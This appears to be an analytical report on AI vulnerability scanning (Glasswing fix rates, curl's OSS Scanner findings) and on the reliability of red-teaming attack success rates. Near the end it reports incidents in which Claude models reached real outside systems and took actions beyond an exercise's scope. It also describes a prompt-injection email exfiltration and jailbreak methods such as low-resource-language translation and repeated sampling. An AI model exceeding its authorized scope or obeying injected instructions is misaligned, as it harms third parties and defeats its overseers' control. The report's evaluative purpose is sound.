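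*Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, identifies the bottleneck as the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws, rather than the ability to find them. For each finding, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

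Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals for open-source software on a dashboard. On November 2, 2026, they were as follows.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 4.9% |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% |
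| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much worse figure, with only 217 findings, or 0.57% of the total, marked as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, used Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a separate public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

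Either percentage is a poor measure of how well maintainers respond, because most of the findings never reached them. The losses fall into groups with different causes:

- **Unreviewed.** Outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these straight to maintainers, which leaves 28,365, or three-quarters of the total, that had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer. Nobody knows how many are real. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings for review, so the rate may be lower for the rest.
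- **Undisclosed.** The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some are repeats or bugs that other people had already reported. Others are real flaws waiting for a report, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity.
- **Unfixed.** Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Many of the other reports were probably recent, and some of the unreviewed ones will turn out to be false positives.

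Only the last group reflects how maintainers responded, and 12% is still low. The rate seems to be higher when organizations fix their own code. According to Anthropic's May update, customers of Claude Security, its commercial scanner, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. The update doesn't give the number of findings the Claude Security customers started with, so readers can't calculate their fix rate.

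### Why the counts of fixes disagree

The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down into 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 217 fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Anthropic had sent many of the 5,276 entries in the first three groups to maintainers without review, so the article is too generous in describing them all as validated.

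The dashboard and the ledger have nearly the same number of reports, but the dashboard has 629 patches and the ledger has only 217. Garrity (2026), the VulnCheck researcher behind both analyses, noted an earlier gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*: in September, the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger had 202. The gap may exist because Anthropic reveals the details of each ledger entry in stages, so recent patches may not appear there yet.

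The ledger and the dashboard show different trends in fixes. VulnCheck used the ledger, which gained 15 fixes between September and November, to conclude that fixes have stalled. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period, which is too many to call a stall, though both numbers are tiny next to the roughly 11,800 findings that Claude added in that time.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's findings wait in the queue. Anthropic found many of the duplicates among findings it had already reported, so they added to maintainers' work. Garrity's worry about delay has better support in the September analysis, which identified 18 flaws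 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

The 94.2% confirmation rate is also consistent with the duplicates, because Anthropic counts a finding from Claude as confirmed if the bug exists, even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The share of reports that maintainers find useful is therefore likely to be lower.

Severity ratings, which largely determine which findings people look at first, are another weak point. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. They rated most of the others "high", a small disagreement, but rated 22 medium or low. Maintainers disagreed more. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two categories,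 while maintainers had put 51.3% there.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that most findings can wait. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. But both companies take their counts from the same public pages, so the arithmetic is easy to check. Anthropic (2026) also conceded, when it launched a broader security program in October, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

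### curl and the cost of unreviewed reports

By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 findings. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, skips its own human review and sends Claude's findings directly to projects that sign up, whose maintainers check them.

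There was some reason to think Anthropic's scanning service would work. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anthropic also aims the service at projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to its *OSS Scanner*.

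One such project is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on a huge number of devices. Its maintainers asked to join, and on November 5 they received a single email with 45 reported vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one medium severity and 44 low. According to an interim count by VulnCheck, which covered the 34 reports the maintainers had made public by then, they had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine.

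Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers ultimately confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs", meaning real mistakes with no meaningful security risk. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if a finding has to be a vulnerability, and 91% if it only has to be a bug. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but that findings were labeled vulnerabilities far too readily. The distinction is partly a matter of policy, and curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, "just bugs" made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

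The maintainers worked quickly and had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by November 18. That is a far better rate than for Glasswing as a whole, but it took up skilled people's time on bugs that, as Stenberg notes, users tend never to run into. He also complains that AI-written reports are far too long, even for simple problems. He thinks it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

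This is only one project, it is unusually well run, and many people have already searched its code. A scan of neglected code might turn up more serious flaws, but the maintainers would probably have less time to check them. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who has found Anthropic's reports as good as those written by people and sometimes better, particularly when they include a working attack that an engineer can run to confirm the flaw.

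### From a confirmed flaw to a working repair

Many organizations are slow to install patches, even for flaws that attackers are already using. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) summarizes the latest yearly data breach report from Verizon, a telecoms company. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Moody's, the credit rating firm, found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

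These medians may understate how long repairs take. If organizations fully fix only 26% of the flaws, the median for all flaws can't be 43 days, so that figure presumably covers only finished repairs. The same problem affects Anthropic's statement in May that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported, so the average didn't yet include the slow repairs.

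AI-driven scanning did not cause the slowdown in Verizon's figures. CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025, before this year's surge in AI findings. A growing backlog is a more likely cause. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organization in Verizon's data faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's image of "a treadmill picking up speed". Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the repair data and sells products for managing such flaws.

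AI could speed up repairs by writing patches too, but the results at curl were mixed. Some of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to analyze the report and write the fix. In the report that was completely wrong, Claude had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. If a team applied such patches automatically, its number of open findings could fall while its code became less secure.

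Installing patches too quickly is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was not a patch for a scanner's finding, but it shows how much damage a defective change can do when it reaches many machines at once. Careful organizations test patches before installing them to avoid such damage, so part of the 43 days presumably goes to useful testing.

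Someone also has to verify that the repair worked. Rerunning the scanner provides weak evidence, because scanners often flag repaired code and a code change can hide a flaw from the scanner without removing it. Rerunning an attack that used to succeed is a better test, although it covers only that attack. That limitation probably matters even more for chatbots, where a repair may consist of new instructions or more training, and the model may then refuse the original prompt but comply with a paraphrase.

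Even a verified patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic makes this point about its own figure of 629, which counts the fixes maintainers have released, not the computers running them.

### When it is reasonable to leave a finding unfixed

Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, report that real attacks concentrate in a small, high-impact subset of known flaws. They advise defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. A flaw in code that no outsider can reach may rank low on all of these, and fixing it could take time away from one that ranks high.

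A rough calculation can help a company decide whether to fix a flaw. Suppose the repair would cost $1,200 in staff time, and the flaw has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $500 a year. If the company plans to retire the program in 12 months, leaving the flaw alone is cheaper. If it plans to keep the program for five years, the expected loss is $2,500 and the repair is worth making. If attackers start using the flaw and the yearly chance rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes $10,000 a year, and the repair pays for itself in under two months.

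That last possibility is common enough to plan for. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) analyzed 1,656 flaws that the US government lists as exploited. For 46.9% of them, more than a year passed between publication and listing. This figure overstates the delay somewhat, since attackers can exploit a flaw long before the government lists it, but it is still a good reason to revisit old decisions. The delay also weakens one of VulnCheck's arguments. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but most of those flaws had been public for less than a year.

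A decision to leave a finding unfixed should include a reason, the name of the person who made it and a date to review it. Organizations call the formal version "risk acceptance". Of curl's 45 reports, the 36 "just bugs" could reasonably have waited, because people had read them and judged the danger negligible. That reason doesn't apply to the 28,365 Glasswing findings that no firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received, because nobody has yet established which of them are dangerous.

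## Does an AI red-teaming score measure what it seems to?

A maintainer can check a reported code flaw by opening the file. In an AI scan, software called a judge has usually decided which replies are failures before any person reads one, and the attack success rate depends on those decisions. Researchers have tested the judges in AI scanners, including garak's, so there is direct evidence on how far to trust that rate.

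### The formula

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the attack success rate in a way that makes the judge visible. With *J* for the judge, their formula is

ASR(*J*) = (1/*N*) Σ *J*(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ)).

Here *N* is the number of attacks, *x*ᵢ is one attack and *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the system's reply to it. The judge takes both and returns 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 if not. The scan adds up the ones and divides by *N*.

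The formula includes the attacks and the judge as well as *M*, the system, so changing the attacks or the judge can change the rate while the system stays the same. People still tend to read the result as a fact about the system alone. The judge is easier to overlook than the attacks, because a dashboard can show the rate without showing how success was determined.

### One set of replies, two judges

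Erez and colleagues ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They repeated each scan three times, collecting about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Each pair was labelled by garak's own judges and then by an LLM, Grok 4.1, which followed general instructions on what counts as a successful attack. Of the judges built into garak, 82% are rules that look for particular words or patterns. Since the replies were identical, any difference in the measured attack success rate came from the judges.

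The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories. That is a low threshold, but in six categories they disagreed on more than half. The disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another, where the attacks try to get a model to go along with false claims. A rate as high as 97% looks more like the result of different definitions of success than of carelessness by either judge.

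To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the pairs in the 22 categories, following step-by-step instructions. garak's judges matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89%. The table gives the figures for five categories.

| What the attacks try to do | garak's judge matched GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 matched GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Get support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
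| Get malware written | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Get around safety rules with "Do Anything Now" scripts | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Get the model to discuss controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Get memorized text repeated | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The paper describes the rise from 72% to 89% as a gain in accuracy, but the main reference labels came from another LLM, GPT-5.2. If LLMs share blind spots, these figures overstate Grok's accuracy. The paper's first author labelled only 200 replies by hand to check this, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the reply a success and the person labelled it a failure.

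If the 7% error rate in the reference labels is accurate, it is too low to explain the whole gap. Even if every mistake had counted against garak's judges and in favor of Grok, the true figures would be 79% for garak's judges and 82% for Grok. So Grok was probably better on average, by an uncertain margin. But garak's judges matched the reference more often in four of the 22 categories, including memorized text, where searching for a known string is a sensible way to check. Neither Grok nor garak's judges did well on controversial topics, probably because nobody had defined precisely what the attack was supposed to achieve.

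Replacing only the few judges with the most room for improvement raised the match to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing every judge added $5.25 and raised the match to 89.3%, slightly below the 89.9% reached by replacing 17.

Erez and colleagues also state that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. For each category, they took the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew a band of that width on either side of the reported rate. This band isn't an ordinary margin of error, which describes how much a rate might move with another random sample of attacks. If two judges disagree on a third of the replies, swapping them moves the rate by 33 percentage points only if all the disagreements go the same way. If half go each way, the rate doesn't change.

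The ±33% is therefore a worst case for two particular LLM judges, and it leaves out any mistakes that both make. It may also be slightly too low as a maximum, because the same method would give about ±40 points for the 59.5% match on controversial topics.

### Other tests of judges

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues hand-labelled 1,045 replies from scans by four tools and found similar trouble. Garak did worst, with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The study left out every reply whose outcome was debatable, so judging was easier than it would be in a real scan.

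Some of the mistakes were crude. One model said it was "able and willing to make unethical content", and a rule marked the reply as safe because it contained the word "unethical". LLM judges made odder mistakes. One judge marked a model's refusal to help hack a school's computer as a failure because it didn't include a way for users to report problems, a requirement that another LLM in the same scanner had made up.

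These were 2024 versions of the tools, and their developers have since changed them. But Erez and colleagues tested a much newer version of garak, so the problem had not gone away by 2026.

Using an LLM instead of a word rule also makes the rate depend on the wording of the LLM's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge, Claude Sonnet, 12 versions of its instructions. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from rewording that kept the structure and framing of the instructions the same. If a scanner's vendor edits the judge's instructions, a customer's trend line could jump even if the customer's system hasn't changed.

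The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong, in the hope that the model's safety training covers it less well. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when a keyword rule counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7%, the lowest, when an LLM judge checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

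The most discouraging result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which had people label 6,642 replies that one LLM judge had flagged as harmful. It then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and they did little better than chance.

Judges may be more accurate in an ordinary scan, because most replies there are plain refusals, which are presumably easy to recognize and which this test left out. But an attack success rate counts the flagged replies, so it matters a great deal how many of them are actually harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Flags were especially unreliable for an attack that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the judge flags.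 In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Let *a* be the true attack success rate, *r* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

reported rate = *r* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how judge errors distort comparisons. When few attacks succeed, these errors can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a scan runs 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeed, and the judge catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. It catches 16 of the 20 successes and also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The dashboard therefore shows 65 successes, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true rate of 2%, and about three quarters of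 those reported successes are false.

Suppose the developers fix the system so that no attack succeeds. The judge still flags 5% of the 1,000 failed attacks as successful, so the dashboard shows 5%.

| Situation | True rate | Share of failures wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 2% | 5% | 6.5% |
| After a complete fix | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| No fix, but a better judge | 2% | 1% | 2.6% |

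The developers have removed every weakness that the scan could find, yet the reported rate has fallen by less than a quarter. With 1,000 attacks, chance alone could produce that drop. If they had instead left the system alone and switched to a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of failed attacks, the rate would have fallen to 2.6%, a much larger apparent improvement.

Running more attacks doesn't correct the judge's errors. If nobody has measured those errors, the 95% confidence interval that garak can print beside a rate accounts only for sampling error. In the example before the fix, the interval would run from about 5% to 8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. With 10,000 attacks, it would narrow to between 6% and 7% but still be centered on the wrong rate.

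If *r* and *f* are known, it is possible to work backwards from the reported rate. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out their method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for LLM judges. In the notation above it is

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the developers believe that the judge wrongly flags 4% of failed attacks instead of 5%, they get a true rate of 3.3%, and if they believe it flags 6%, they get 0.7%. Estimating *f* to within one percentage point would require a person to label about 1,800 replies to failed attacks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method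 that needs fewer human labels, though it still needs some. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's errors together and rules out implausible values for the errors.

Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge used for quality control of AI agents handling transactions, not for red teaming. The judge recognized about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

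That claim is a little too strong. If someone knew that the judge caught 20% of failures, zero flags in 1,000 independent attempts would still put the true failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But usually nobody has measured the judge's recall on the particular system being tested, and in that case the paper is right. A reported 0% could come from a safe system or from a judge that doesn't recognize how the system fails.

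### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people compare attack success rates without first deciding what the rates are supposed to measure. The researchers all worked at Microsoft, whose own scanner reports attack success rates. Their remedy comes from statistics and the social sciences, where scholars routinely try to measure things with no obvious unit, such as intelligence or democracy.

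They begin with a threat model, which in security is a description of the attacks that a system should withstand. Theirs has three parts:

- a criterion for success, which states exactly which replies would be undesirable;
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things that attackers want and how common each is;
- the conditions, such as what attackers know about the system and what resources they have.

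Once all three are fixed, along with a rule for counting repeated attempts, an attack has a definite probability of success. Statisticians call this probability the estimand, the quantity that the attack success rate estimates using some prompts and a judge. Similarly, 65% of the patients in a drug trial may have survived for three years, but doctors want to know the survival rate among all the patients who might take the drug.

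Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. For example, a drug's two-year survival rate should not be compared with the three-year rate for the standard treatment. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate be a sound measurement of its estimand.

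A bad set of prompts can violate the second condition even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that reported that attacks often got OpenAI's models to break the company's rules on political activities. They compared the ten prompts in that category with the rules. One prompt clearly called for a response that would break them, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials. Answering such a question raises the model's attack success rate but may not break any rule.

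The paper relies mostly on examples from well-known papers and doesn't count how many published comparisons fail, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. Its argument covers only rates, so it doesn't apply to a red team that needs just one confirmed example of harmful behavior.

### How the number of attempts changes the score

Many studies count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works, as garak's hit@5 figure does with five replies per prompt. The score then depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

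1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With a 1% chance per attempt, this gives 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The system is the same in each case.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a widely cited paper, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack got 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and needed only one to succeed. The older attack got one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

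When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for single replies stayed at around 20% under most settings, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra attempts. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of words very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In another study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks had scored 88% on that model. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating an unaltered request was clearly a strong attack.

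Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect with 50 harmful requests. When Llama 2 answered each request once, all three of their judging methods gave a success rate of 0%. When it answered each one 100 times, the LLM judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at roughly 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is easier to attack than current models, but the same effect can occur in any system that sometimes gives a different answer to the same prompt.

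The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real requests vary, and systems with the same 1% average can respond very differently to repeated attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the score is still 1% after 100 attempts at each request, but if 10% of requests succeed one time in ten and the rest never do, it rises to about 10%. The single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and a scan has to make the repeated attempts.

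Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, a system that never fails would still have a garak hit@5 score of about 23%. With 100 replies per prompt, the score would be over 99%. This probably helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues' keyword rule gave a success rate of 100% over the same 100 replies per request.

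### When a comparison is still informative

A judge that makes errors can still show which of two systems is safer. The reported rate can also be written as *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *a*. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, *f* cancels when you subtract one reported rate from the other, which leaves the true difference multiplied by (*r* − *f*). On average, the judge in the earlier example would report a true difference of 20 points as 15, so the safer system would still score better.

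Comparing two systems' scores can mislead if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

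A judge's margin of error can vary with the model being tested. In tests by Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT's judge had a margin of error close to zero for one target model and about 16% for another on the same type of attack, though the samples were small. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while an LLM judge gave them 64% and 36%.

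Comparisons over time have the same weakness if the test changes. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much more often models give unsafe replies when someone attacks them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, an increase of about 7.6 percentage points. The previous version reported an increase of 19.8 points for text models. MLCommons warns against reading the smaller increase as evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

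The best reply to these objections is that some differences between models are too large for them to explain. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, sent six models the same 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. An LLM judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

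Sampling error is only about two points either way at 44%, so it can't explain the gap between 44% and 16%. False positives are an unlikely explanation too. Two models had rates under 1%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than about 1% of their harmless replies. For false positives alone to produce the 44%, it would have had to flag 44% of the worst model's harmless replies. The judge may well have made more mistakes on that model, because a long technical answer is harder to classify than a refusal, but it would have had to make far more.

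Scale has an interest in the result because it sells this kind of testing and benefits when customers believe that models differ in ways they can't see for themselves. Its clients also include leading AI labs, and closed models from such labs scored well. Neither fact makes the figures wrong, and the gap is large enough that a moderate bias in the judging wouldn't change the ranking.

This comparison supports a fairly narrow claim. The prompts were single messages written by people, so the rates apply to someone who asks for help in one message. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use models that way. The rates also don't establish which of the two best models is safer. Under 1% of 1,849 prompts means at most 18 violations each, so a handful of misjudged replies could reverse their order. A person could check all the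 flagged replies for false positives in an afternoon, but would have to sample the other 1,831 or so replies from each model to learn what the judge had missed.

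## What can an AI scan leave untested?

Even if a scanner's judge never makes a mistake, an attack success rate of zero means only that every attack in the scan failed. The system could still fail in use if someone tries an attack the scanner doesn't have, if the weakness is in the product around the model, if an ordinary user relies on a bad answer, or if somebody has changed the system since the scan.

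### What zero failures can prove

Even for attacks like those in the scan, a clean result only limits how often such attacks could succeed. If a large number *n* of independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 failed attacks, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05, and about 0.3% after 1,000.

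| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound, or even zero. But an operator needs three million clean trials to rule out a failure rate above about one in a million uses, and most scans run hundreds or thousands.

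Repeating prompts weakens the bound. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt, so 300 replies come from only 60 prompts. If the five replies to a prompt always agree, the bound rises to about 5%.

A bigger limitation is that the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose the scan's prompts resemble 98% of the inputs the system will face, and the system fails half the time on the other 2%. It will fail at least 10,000 times in a million uses, however many trials it passes in the scan.

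If a scan represents a share *c* of real inputs and the failure rate on those inputs is at most *b*, the overall failure rate could be as high as *c* × *b* + (1 − *c*). When *c* is 98%, that is about 3% after 300 clean trials and still 2% after an unlimited number. In this example, a team that has run a few hundred trials would reduce its uncertainty more by adding the missing kinds of input than by repeating the old ones.

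In practice nobody knows *c*, and it isn't fixed when people are attacking the system, because an attacker who finds a weakness in the untested 2% will use it every time.

### Attacks outside the library

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which can run tests on a target directly. CSET argues that every tool has a built-in threat model, because its developers chose the prompts and the interface with certain attackers, systems and harms in mind. The survey compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Testers given lockpicks and rope will test the locks, while testers given personnel files can test whether someone could talk an employee into opening the vault. A bank worried about its employees being talked into this learns little from a test of its locks.

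CSET distinguishes convenient tools with a fixed set of prompts from tools that let a team write its own tests but take more skill to use. A fixed set may miss weaknesses that appear only over several messages, each depending on the last reply. It also lacks new attacks until a developer adds them, and many of the tools have no active developer. The survey puts garak in the first group, which is a little too simple, since garak's developers have also built an attacking model that writes new prompts. This model widens the range of attacks, but its attacks still aim at goals that someone set.

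People who adapt to a system's defenses can get past even strong ones. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, although the time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### Failures of the whole product

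One example in the CSET survey is an AI assistant that reads and sends a company's email and has access to the company's private data. An attacker sends it an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and emails the data out. To catch this, a scan would have to plant such an email in the inbox and then check the outgoing mail. A scan that sends chat messages and reads the replies does neither. Even if it judged every reply correctly, it could miss the failure, because the assistant might summarize the inbox correctly for its user while sending the data to someone else.

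A tool built to test for that attack would leave other dangers untested. In CSET's example, the same assistant destroys a company's digital infrastructure on its own while working for a user who means no harm.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the whole field has this bias, concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting how models interact with users and other software. They would have red teams examine seven stages of a system's life, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement. At each stage, the team would ask what was done or left undone that could lead to failure under real conditions. The paper draws on practice in cybersecurity and doesn't count failures, so it can't establish what share a scan of the model alone would miss.

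Some serious incidents in 2026 depended on a model's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In a sealed simulation, the same actions would have hurt nobody. A score for the model alone could not have revealed the faulty connection.

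The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI was testing the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% rate doesn't carry over to a product that has them. Results from one configuration are a poor guide to another, whether safeguards are added or removed.

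Scanning the complete application, as OWASP recommends, narrows this gap. It works only if the test version has realistic data and permissions, and if the scanner checks what the tools did as well as what the model wrote.

### Harms that depend on who uses the system and where

The other example system in the CSET survey is a general chatbot with some legal knowledge. Its users may have no legal background and may not know that it makes mistakes. A user asks a sincere question, follows the chatbot's false advice and is fined. This harm involves no attacker, so a library of attack prompts does not test for it.

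The harm a reply does also depends on facts outside the conversation. Advice about how much notice a landlord must give could be right in one state and wrong in another. A lawyer will probably spot the error, while a tenant may lose their home because of it. To label that reply correctly, even a perfect judge would need to know who was asking and where they lived.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that benchmarks and other standard tests also miss risks that arise when people use AI in new fields or for new tasks. A developer whose model is used in hospitals, schools and law firms can't easily track all its uses, let alone test them before release. The report describes trials in real working conditions as a complement to standard tests, along with consulting users and the people a system affects. Both are slow, and a push-button scan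 can't do either.

### Changes after the scan

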